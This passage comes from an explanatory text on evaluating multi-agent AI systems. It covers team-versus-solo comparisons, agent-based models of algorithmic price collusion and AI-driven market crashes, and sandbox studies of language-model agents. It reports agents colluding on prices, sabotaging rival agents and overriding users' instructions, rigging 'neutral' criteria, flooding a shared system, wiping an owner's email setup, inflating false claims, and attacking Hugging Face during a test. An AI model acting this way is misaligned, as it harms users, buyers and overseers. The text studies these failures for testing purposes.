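With Opus 4.1, giving the consulting task to a team instead of a solo agent lowers the score by 0.483, nearly half the scale. (This is the 2.92-point gap divided by the six points between 1 and 7.) Upgrading the model raises the solo consultant's score by only 0.066 but the team's by 0.504 (0.066 + 0.438), so the gap shrinks from −0.483 to −0.045. On the news task, the upgrade raises both scores by 0.213. The new team scores higher than the old solo agent but trails the new solo agent by as much as before.

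Shen and colleagues conclude that in consulting, the upgrade from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 acted specifically on what happens between agents. I think the results are not enough to show this. Solo Opus 4.1 consultants already scored close to the maximum on ethics, so no upgrade could have raised their score by much, and a model that was more cautious everywhere might have produced the same numbers. The consulting teams' business advantage also fell from 0.550 to 0.062, which removes much of the reason to use a team. On two of the scenarios, a few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores, which the averages hide.

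Later models don't show steady progress either. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams caught fewer cases than solo agents. The gap was about 1 percentage point with Sonnet 4.6, 35 with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same model will have a small gap on another.

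Shen and colleagues found no general gap between teams and single agents for the two GPT models they tested, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, but that doesn't mean teams of these models are safe. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics when it worked alone, so the team's score had little room to fall. GPT-5 mini agents often failed to send their emails or got the format wrong, which makes their results a poor test of interaction. The researchers also tried a rubric based on OpenAI's published rules and found a difference in only some scenarios, including the bank loans.

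### When no agent has all the facts

A team can also fail because each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, but each agent knows only one, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three points for A and one for B, although the full count is four to three in B's favour. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Human groups do badly on such problems, according to a 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), because they mostly discuss facts everyone already knows.

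In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed choices of this kind, about hiring, investments or property, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. A majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in Mythos 5 groups and 17–36% of the time in groups of the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach that majority 31% of the time. A solo agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly 100% of the time.

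The solo agent here has more information than any member of the group, so its task is not quite the same, but it is still the right baseline. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that this baseline separates failures of interaction from failures of reasoning, since a problem that one fully informed agent can solve isn't too hard for the model. The result is about competence, not ethics, but it matters for safety if only one agent knows the reason not to go ahead.

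### How much the team's structure matters

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents. They varied the mix of roles, who could email whom, and whether the team was a hierarchy, a hub with spokes, flat or random. None of this changed the scores much. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics affected the scores more.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite position. Topology here means who sees whose output, in what order, and how the group reaches a decision. Four agents (a risk manager, a regulator, a data scientist and a consumer advocate) judged 5,760 invented loan applications. In one arrangement, the agents worked in a chain, each reading the earlier opinions, and the last one decided. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the approval rate ranged from 36% to 95% depending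 only on the order of the agents. In the other arrangement, the agents worked independently and a judge model combined their opinions. The small model then approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores.

So order can matter a great deal. The paper's full title also claims that safety does not depend on model scale or alignment, but the paper's results are evidence against the part about scale. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the range over the 24 orders shrank from 59 points to about 22, and the judge no longer approved nearly everyone. The experiment didn't vary alignment. It also measured approval rates, not harm. Approval rates of 36% and 95% can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't establish which is wrong.

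The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers varied different things. Shen and colleagues changed the connections between agents, but the communications director wrote the final proposal in every team. Bajaj and colleagues changed who spoke first and who made the decision. Who can talk to whom may matter little as long as the same agent decides. The software teams' results fit this explanation, since adding a group chat didn't reliably help them and giving one agent authority over safety usually did. A tester who can run only a few variations should probably start by varying the order of work and who makes the final decision.

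### Where the comparison stops working

Some tasks have no solo version. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the pricing agents of rival shops will collude, as Anthropic's agents did in a simulated market. A single agent that sets every shop's price is a monopolist and would charge the high price from the start. The group would look no worse than the solo agent, even if it had formed a cartel. The tester needs another reference point, such as the prices each agent charges against scripted competitors. The same problem arises when agents have conflicting instructions, because a single agent that received all the instructions would notice the contradiction.

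Even when a solo version of the task exists, the tester must decide whether to equalise computation, elapsed time or number of attempts, and these can give different answers. In the sepsis task, teams tried a wider range of approaches than solo agents did, so some of their cheap and dangerous programs may have come from searching more rather than from interaction. The tester can check this by adding a third arm, in which several agents work on the whole task without communicating and a fixed rule picks one of their results. The instruction to simulate a team's deliberations may instead hide some of the gap between teams and solo agents, by making the solo agent behave partly like a team.

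How the solo agent and the team should be matched depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing which to use should run each as they would deploy it, including any extra effort the team brings. To attribute a failure to interaction, the tester has to equalise everything else. Even then, the difference in results doesn't show which agent was responsible. To find that out, the tester has to do further runs, swapping the model behind one agent at a time.

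## Building and checking an agent-based model

Language-model agents are slow and expensive to run. The largest consulting team that Shen and colleagues tested had 16 agents and wrote one proposal. Some failures appear only with hundreds of participants or after years of repeated interactions. An investigator can study these failures with an agent-based model, in which each agent is a short program.

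One stock-market model described below has 500 institutions trading over 5,040 periods, or about 2.5 million decisions per run. Using a language model for each decision would take as many queries, and a study needs many runs. Programmed agents also give the investigator full control of the causes. For example, the investigator can delete an agent's memory without changing anything else about it, whereas telling a language model to ignore what it remembers may not work.

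### The procedure

1. Choose the agents, the state, the rules, the timing and the outcome. The state is everything that can change from one step to the next. For the two booksellers, the state is a pair of prices, the rules are two multiplications and the outcome is the price level. Timing matters more than it seems to. If both programs had updated at the same moment each day, using the other's price from the day before, the price would have needed two days to grow by 27% instead of one.
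2. Set the parameters from data, which modellers call calibration, and write down which facts went into it.
3. Sweep the parameters. Run the model over a grid of values, with many runs at each point, because chance affects each run.
4. Look for thresholds, where a small change in a parameter produces a large change in the outcome, and note how close the calibrated values are to them.
5. Test the model against facts that played no part in the calibration. A model tuned to reproduce average prices gets no credit for reproducing them.

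The rules can come from measurements on real AI models. For example, the S-shaped response curves that De Marzo and colleagues estimated could serve as the rules in a simulation of 50,000 agents as easily as in one of 50.

### Pricing programs that learn from their profits

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a model to test whether pricing programs can settle on high prices without being designed to and without communicating. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each chooses from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states.

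Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with one number for every price in every state, 3,375 in all. Each number estimates the total profit from charging that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program revises one number:

Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q_old(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q_old(s′, a′)]

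Here s is the state, a is the price the firm charged, π is the profit it earned, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the prices a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets the weight given to new experience, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future profit. Suppose the old number is 4.0, the firm earns 0.3, the highest number in the next state is 4.2, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The term in brackets is 0.3 + 0.95 × 4.2 = 4.29, and the new number is 0.85 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 4.29, or about 4.04.

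The program chooses every price at random at first, then gradually shifts to charging the price with the highest number. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the probability of a random price falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

A solo test would not reveal a problem with such a program. In an environment that doesn't change, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the most profitable choices under fairly general conditions, and when a rival's price is fixed at the competitive level, the most profitable choice is to match it. That guarantee no longer applies when the rival is also learning.

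To measure the outcome, the researchers used an index of profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

In this formula, π is the average profit per firm once the programs' behavior has settled, π_N is the profit per firm under competition, and π_M is the profit per firm if the firms acted as one monopolist. If each firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, an index of 0.85 means that each earns 142.50. The index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions.

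### Checking that the high prices are collusion

High prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory raised prices even more than programs with memory. A program without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, so nothing stops either firm from undercutting the other. Those programs probably kept prices high because they had failed to learn what was profitable.

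Calvano and colleagues therefore took away what collusion needs. When they made the programs short-sighted by reducing δ to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. (The index can reach 0.12 under competition, because the competitive price isn't on the menu and the nearest price above it is slightly more profitable.)

They then tested the settled programs by forcing one to cut its price for a single period while the other kept following its learned strategy. The product costs 1 to make, and the competitive price is about 1.47. In sessions where both firms had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program responded to a forced cut of any size by lowering its own price by about 13%, to around 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the firm that made it by 3–4% on average.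 Across all sessions, cutting the price to the level that was best in the short run was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

When the forced price cut was small, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. That makes sense as punishment and is hard to explain as a stable system returning to equilibrium after a disturbance. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its industry, which they could never do with a human manager.

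### Objections to the pricing result

The most serious practical objection is that training takes too long. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. If firms changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their programs in simulation before using them. But a program trained against one rival may meet a different one, so they tested settled programs with new partners. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which means most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original time. A tenth of eight years is nearly ten months, which is still short enough to matter in a real market.

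The result might also depend on well-chosen parameters. Calvano and colleagues tested 100 learning rates and 100 rates at which random pricing dies away, running 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations. The average index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. They left out fast learning rates and programs that barely explore, which they expected to learn badly, so the test covers only sensible settings.

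Changing the market made more difference. With three firms the index was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. When a competitor entered and left at random, the index fell below 0.60 and punishments became so mild that price cuts were often profitable. The researchers tried these changes one at a time, but a real market would combine several. In most simulations, the competing firms also ran the same algorithm, which may make coordination easier.

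Researchers also disagree about how the programs explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that, like the ones above, learn only about the price they have just charged. Responding in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out that these programs differ from earlier ones in whether they try new prices randomly or mechanically. They maintain that such programs learn genuine collusion when they explore randomly.

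### High prices without any punishment

The programs in that model see each other's prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied programs that don't, and treat profit as if it depended only on their own price. For each price on its menu, such a program adds a bonus to the average profit so far:

index = average profit + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the firm has charged that price. The program charges whichever price has the highest index, and the bonus leads it to retry prices it has rarely used. For a real monopolist, this method is certain to find the best price in the long run.

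In the simulated market, each of two firms sells 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price), and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. When both firms charge 0.80, each earns 0.192. If only one firm cuts its price to 0.60, it earns 0.252, and its program would record that the cut raised profit. But if both cut to 0.60 in the same period, each earns 0.180, and both programs record that the cut lowered profit, which makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is.

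When demand has little random noise, two independent programs end up trying the same prices at the same time. The index depends only on past profits and how often each price has been tried, so programs with the same profit history calculate the same next price. With two prices and no noise, Hansen and colleagues prove that the firms' prices are identical from the third period on and that the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero. In simulations with 91 prices and two million periods, firms ended up near the monopoly price when noise was low and near the competitive price when it was high.

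Two substitutions confirmed the mechanism. Programs that picked a random price 1% of the time, and otherwise the price with the best average, ended up at competitive prices at every noise level, so a little independent randomness is enough to repair the failure. When one firm copied the other's price, both ended up at the monopoly price at every noise level. The failure therefore has both causes distinguished in the first section: the firms' programs are alike, and their prices affect each other's profits.

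Hansen and colleagues also compared the model with price records for 830 products on Amazon. The prices of the top two sellers tended to be either almost unrelated or almost perfectly correlated, as in the simulations. The researchers estimated how steady demand was from how regularly new reviews appeared. On the products with the steadiest demand, the top two sellers charged more relative to the other sellers, which also fits the model. But the researchers couldn't observe the sellers' programs or costs, and they don't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

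### A stock market with AI traders

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, simulated 500 institutional investors, 1,000 noise traders, whose orders carry no information, and a market maker who sets the price in response to orders. The 5,040 periods represent about 20 years of trading days. Each institution that uses AI receives an estimate of what the asset is worth:

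signal = v + ρη + √(1 − ρ²)·ν

Here v is the true value, η is an error that all the AI systems share, and ν is an error specific to one institution. When hundreds of institutions trade on such signals, their individual errors largely cancel out, but the shared error doesn't. The parameter ρ runs from 0, where AI systems err independently, to 1, where they all receive the same signal. Institutions that rely on human judgment have independent errors.

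Shared errors alone would be a correlated failure. Meng and Chen add feedback: AI predictions move prices, which then influence the value that the AI systems are predicting. A shock of size 1 causes a further shock of size r, then r², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r). In their formula, r is the share of institutions using AI times ρ times the strength of the feedback, divided by how far an order moves the price. Meng and Chen estimate from market data that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger.

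In the simulation, the largest fall in the asset's price was 13.8% when 10% of institutions used AI and ρ was 0.3, and 39.8% when 90% used AI and ρ was 0.7. Both adoption and ρ changed, so the 2.9-fold increase cannot be attributed to adoption alone. Isolating the effect of adoption requires comparing runs with the same ρ.

Several of the findings follow from the assumptions. The formula for r is zero if there are no shared errors or no feedback, so both are necessary for amplification by construction. Irreversibility follows from the assumption that people's judgment gets worse whenever they rely on AI. In the simulation, human skill fell to the lowest value the program allowed. Meng and Chen describe this as confirming lock-in, but it only confirms that the program implements their assumptions.

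The effect of a speed bump, a rule that slows down trading, is more informative because it contradicted the theory. The equations predicted that slower trading would reduce risk slightly or leave it unchanged. In the simulation, the speed bump made extreme losses worse because the fast AI traders withdrew and the slow traders couldn't take their place. This outcome wasn't written into the simulation's rules, and whether real markets behave this way is untested.

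The calibration is weaker evidence than it looks. Meng and Chen chose parameters so that the simulated returns resembled US share returns in volatility, asymmetry, the frequency of extreme days and the tendency of turbulent days to cluster. But US shares had these properties long before AI trading, and the model also includes random jumps in value at a rate set to match historical crashes, so a model without AI traders might fit just as well. The adoption results fit the paper's own data less well. Simulated adoption rose from 10% to about 40% over 20 years, whereas Meng and Chen estimate from investors' filings that actual adoption is already about 70%.

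### Economies with language models inside the agents

Some recent simulations keep the programmed environment of an agent-based model but let language models make the decisions. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 firms that decide whether to adopt AI tools and whether to insure against the losses these may cause. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, made the firms' decisions over 100 rounds. The researchers set the risks by having an AI agent carry out office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, 68,058 times and converting its failures into financial losses.

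When insurance was available, 84% of firms ended up using AI, compared with 75% when it wasn't. An average of 1.33 firms per run went bankrupt with insurance, compared with 4.33 without it. There were only three pairs of runs, so the bankruptcy result is based on a total of four bankruptcies with insurance and 13 without.

One of the study's validity tests can't fail. It checks whether firms have limited attention, as real firms do, by counting how many of the four AI vendors each firm considers. The count is always three because the program shows each firm exactly three. Other tests in the study are more useful, such as the one that checks whether firms' choices vary with what their peers adopt. That test could have failed, since the language model's output might not have depended on that information.

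*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public online world in which language models control tens of thousands of agents that eat, study, work, manufacture goods and trade, and human users can steer the agents. The researchers checked 555,402 market records for patterns common in real markets, and found that extreme price changes were more frequent than a bell curve would give and that turbulent periods clustered together. However, the resemblance to real markets is loose. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme changes are, is 0 for a bell curve and had a median of 137 in this world. Meng and Chen's target for daily US share returns was an excess kurtosis of 1 to 7 (an ordinary kurtosis of 4 to 10). Commodities in a game need not behave like shares, but the test is easy to pass if both 7 and 137 count as a match.

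Fan and colleagues also found that better-educated agents were richer, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Under the rules, agents could enter some occupations only after enough study, so part of this correlation was built into the model.

Language models in a simulation can behave in ways that nobody programmed, but the investigator loses much of the control that made agent-based modelling attractive. Calvano and colleagues could look up in a table what a pricing program would do in any of its 225 states, but nobody can do that for Qwen3-8B. The cost of queries also limits the number of runs in a study.

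### When several models fit the same facts

Different sets of rules can produce the same aggregate outcome, a problem known as equifinality. For example, both pricing models end with two firms charging well above the competitive price, but in one the programs punish price cuts, and in the other they have merely learned something false about demand. An investigator who sees only the prices can't tell which has happened.

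A forced price cut should distinguish the two models. In the model by Calvano and colleagues, the rival retaliates and the cut loses money. In the one by Hansen and colleagues, the rival's program doesn't observe the cut, and one bad period hardly changes an average over two million periods. A firm that cuts its price from 0.80 to 0.60 there would therefore probably earn 0.252 instead of 0.192 and lose little afterward.

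Meng and Chen looked for a similar way to distinguish their explanation of crashes from an older one, in which investors with different amounts of debt have to sell at different speeds. The returns of AI-using institutions should be about as spread out in a crisis as in calm times if shared errors are to blame, and more spread out if debt is. The spread was 1.08 times as large in a crisis among these institutions, compared with 1.41 times among the others. This is only weak evidence for shared errors, because the data are quarterly and cover few crises, and failing to detect a difference between crisis and calm periods doesn't show there is none.

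### When the rules change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can stop holding under another, because people adapt. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to learning programs. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning on an online platform. The sellers' prices were above the competitive level under ordinary conditions, as in the study by Calvano and colleagues, but fell when the platform displayed only the cheapest sellers.

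Under a subtler rule, a seller that cut its price stayed on display in later periods unless it raised the price again or a rival undercut it by more than a set margin. This made it harder for rivals to punish a price cut. Prices fell much further, and consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay, sometimes rose by more than 75%. An analyst who had recorded how sellers set prices under the old rule and assumed their behavior would not change would have missed most of this effect.

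Johnson and colleagues avoided the mistake by having the programs learn from scratch under each rule. That helps only if the learning method stays the same, and a company whose profits fall may well buy different software. With language-model agents, an update to the underlying model can suddenly change the learning method too.

### Behaviour that the model leaves out

An agent-based model can't show a behaviour that its author didn't make possible. Insurance can make firms careless, since someone else pays for part of the damage. Yuan and colleagues held this effect constant, so their simulation can't test an obvious objection to the policy they propose, that insured firms would take more risks with AI. The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues can only choose one of 15 prices, so they can't write to their competitors and propose a cartel, as language-model agents can.

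A failure in a model at least shows that the stated rules can produce it, but the absence of a failure is much weaker evidence. For example, if a simulation has no channel between its agents, varying its parameters will never produce a hidden message board like the one in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

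## Running a sandbox of language-model agents

To find behaviour like the hidden message board before deployment, a tester has to watch real language-model agents interact in a sandbox. The sandbox has to be properly closed, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Three platforms

Melting Pot, the oldest of the three, tests agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. A developer trains a population of agents in one of these worlds, then places some of them in the same world with agents they did not train with. Because the world is familiar, their score measures how well they cope with the unfamiliar agents, an ability that *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls social generalisation. The first version had about 85 such scenarios, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). The idea also applies to language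 models, since a group that behaves well among copies of itself may not do so among other agents.

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced Concordia in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. It uses language models for both the agents and their world. An agent receives an observation in words, retrieves relevant memories and writes the action it will attempt, such as buying a house. A separate "game master" determines what happens and sends out new observations. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) explains that the game master also keeps the records and can refuse the purchase if the agent doesn't have enough money.

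According to *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), testers build Concordia's agents and environments from reusable components, so they can change one part without changing the rest. They can also divide a run into scenes, each with a fixed place, cast and set of events. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses scenes to impose the constraints of a laboratory experiment.

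The game master is the weak point because its mistakes become facts in the simulated world. If it fails to record a payment, an honest agent can appear to have cheated. The log should therefore record what each agent attempted separately from the outcome the game master assigned. When ordinary software can work out the consequences, as it can with prices or files, a game master adds a source of error for no benefit.

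*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a more specialised platform, a market where some agents buy for consumers and others sell for businesses. The agents search for one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. Because the consumers and businesses are synthetic, a tester can calculate how much the consumers gained and compare this with what ideal agents would have achieved.

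### Choosing the conditions

The pricing experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) illustrates most of the design choices. Four agents set prices for 200 rounds in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In the prompt, Lee told each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't explain how demand worked. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and carried over a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each, but couldn't send messages. Lee used cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning at the lowest setting, in 11 combinations with 20 runs each.

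The tester should choose the outcome measure first. Lee used the profit index from Calvano and colleagues, which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Markets with four GPT-5 nano agents had an average price of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and profits were low because customers had left. The index for these markets averaged −0.15, which looks like fierce competition. Lee therefore also sorted runs into five categories, including one for prices far above the monopoly level. A tester can find such gaps in a measure before the first run by making up extreme results and checking how the measure would score them.

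Collusion doesn't always involve similar prices, so a measure of price matching can miss it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms divided a market by specialising in different products, without exchanging messages.

The choice of models had a large effect on the profit index. Markets with four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents averaged 0.79, those with four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents 0.72, and those with four DeepSeek agents 0.24. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini agents averaged 0.92, but a market with one agent from each of the four models averaged only 0.02. It is less clear whether mixing models has an effect of its own. Lee calls the market with all four models significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, with a p-value of 0.017. After correction for the study's seven mixed markets, the p-value rises to 0.117, and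 none of the mixing effects is significant.

The effect on stability is much clearer. Prices settled in at most 5 of 20 runs in every combination that included GPT agents, compared with at least 14 of 20 in every combination without them. Mixed groups also need separate records for each agent. Gemini agents opened at the highest price and helped keep prices up, but in mixed markets they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced slightly below them.

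Lee treats each run as one observation, although the outcome is measured over its last 50 rounds. This is correct because prices within a run barely change once they settle, so 20 runs provide 20 pieces of evidence, not 1,000. Individual runs can also differ widely from the average. Half the all-DeepSeek markets ended near competitive profits and a quarter near monopoly profits, so few were close to the average of 0.24.

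The number of agents matters most when they depend on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the shared version, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, which a tester who measured only the merge rate would have mistaken for coordination. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real sharing of code.

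Larger groups also tend to get more resources. In another experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working independently found 21. But the group used about four times as much text and could search anywhere, while the independent agents searched only assigned areas. Within those areas, both approaches yielded similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same amount of text.

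Memory affects how well agents perform as well as how they behave. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices as a monopolist. It found the best price in 12 of 12 runs when notes carried over between rounds, but in only 6 of 12 without them. A group without memory might therefore avoid collusion only because its members price badly.

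Memory can also cause failures over longer periods. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the AI Village, where 27 agents from several developers work eight hours a day on shared goals. Each agent updates its memory after every 40 actions and condenses it when it gets too long. Doubts tend to disappear in the process. In one project, the charity Heifer International politely turned down a benefits checker that the agents had built. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A sandbox that runs for an hour leaves little time for a claim to grow like this. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, though, so it can't show how much of the growth came from memory and how much from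 agents repeating one another.

The tester can choose a duration by running a long pilot and seeing when outcomes settle. Lee's pilot lasted 300 rounds and showed that 200 were enough. Lee also chose not to stop runs early when prices looked stable, because some models changed course late.

Tools and communication channels determine what the agents can do to one another. The tester should list everything that one agent can write and another can read, including filenames and public listings, then run the same group with and without each channel. The log should contain every message, action and change to the environment, along with the exact prompts and model versions. Saving the complete state at each step is worth the storage because it lets the tester return to any step, change one thing and rerun the group.

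### Four experiments by Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published several sandbox experiments with Claude models. In one, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Testing one agent alone might have shown this, depending on what the test measured. A single agent that sends 30 requests a second may get all its jobs through, so a test that checks only whether jobs finish would miss the problem. A test that counted requests would record 108,000 an hour, which the tester could multiply by the planned number of agents. But if agents send more requests when the queue is busy, the tester would also have to vary how busy it looks. The two figures don't measure the harm very well, because many of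 the requests were presumably retries and Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted. Completed jobs as a share of capacity would be a better measure.

The pricing game had three to eight sellers, which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

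A solo test could probably have caught part of the first result. Anthropic quotes an agent offering to coordinate in round 1, so a tester might see the same offer by giving one agent a scripted competitor and a way to message it. Only a group test can show whether such agreements last. In the version without a private channel, matching prices don't prove collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs can also end up at the same price. The relevant measure is how far the price is above the competitive level, but Anthropic doesn't report this or the number of runs.

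The experiment with contradictory tasks, in which Claude agents fought over the programming language of a shared codebase, provides much stronger evidence. Anthropic put three copies of one model in each group without telling them about one another, and ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. All the models resorted to sabotage. Episodes ended in one of four ways: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unresolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or remained unresolved.

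A solo test would not have shown this conflict, since a single agent with one of these tasks has no other agent to conflict with. It is therefore the clearest interaction-only failure of the four. With 120 episodes per model, the difference between Mythos 5 and the older models is far too large to be due to chance.

Recording only how episodes end misses some of the harm. In some episodes, Mythos agents locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so a second measure should record whether any agent used force at any point. Even a peaceful truce can be a doubtful outcome. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

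Anthropic also found that copies of a model often make the same choice. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, where agents could build anything, over half chose one of two kinds of program.

Testing agents individually can reveal their tendency to make the same choice, provided the tester runs the same prompt many times and counts how often each answer appears. A single run might show only that an agent chose a sensible name for a branch, for example. This sameness is a source of correlated failure, and it starts to cause harm through interaction when the agents share something, such as a code repository. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

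### Price collusion under closer control

Fish and colleagues studied a simpler market than Anthropic's, with two GPT-4 agents that could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate. The researchers did 21 runs of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first added a warning not to undermine profitability, while the second added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and total profits came close to the monopoly level with the first.

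To find out why, the researchers reset the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The agents' written plans therefore had some effect on their prices.

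Ordinary tests of a single model showed no sign of collusion. As a monopolist, GPT-4 found the most profitable price, which is what its user would want. ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

The effect also appeared in a newer model. In 21 runs from February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the first prompt and a high reasoning setting charged an average price of 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Their profits correspond to about 0.43 on the index that Lee used.

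It is less certain whether this is collusion in the strict sense, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high, though buyers pay the high price either way. With the first prompt, a competitor's price cut of 0.20 predicted a cut of only about 0.02 in the agent's next price. In Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini agents cut their prices after only about a fifth of new undercuts after the first 30 rounds. Forcing a price cut, as in the study by Calvano and colleagues, would test the threat more directly.

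### What an open-ended exploration can establish

Some sandboxes have no fixed task. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and long-term memory, and put them on the chat platform Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

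One researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a secret from its owner, then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so after some back and forth it reset its whole local email setup. The owner could no longer use the agent's email, but the message remained in the online mailbox. Another agent refused to give out a social security number but forwarded the full email that contained it.

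A single case like this disproves the claim that an agent would never do such a thing. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that critical vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often failures occur. Their eleven main case studies can't provide a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for failures and changed their approach as they went. They also describe five cases in which agents resisted or a feared failure didn't happen, but these are only some of the unsuccessful attempts to cause failures.

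The study also can't show which model is safer, since different people approached different agents with different requests. And it reveals little about what agents do when left alone, because humans started most of the actions and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run.

Both cases above involve one agent and a person, so testing the agent alone could have found them. Kozobarich recounts a case from the same study that is closer to group failure. Two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them, so a test that scored only the decision would have passed them. But both had relied on the same identity signal, which might have been compromised, and they then treated their agreement as independent confirmation.

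Exploration is most useful for finding scenarios to test under controlled conditions. For example, Anthropic based its experiment with contradictory tasks on behaviour it had seen in real use. It then ran a fixed set-up 120 times per model to measure how often the behaviour occurred.

### How a sandbox misleads from within

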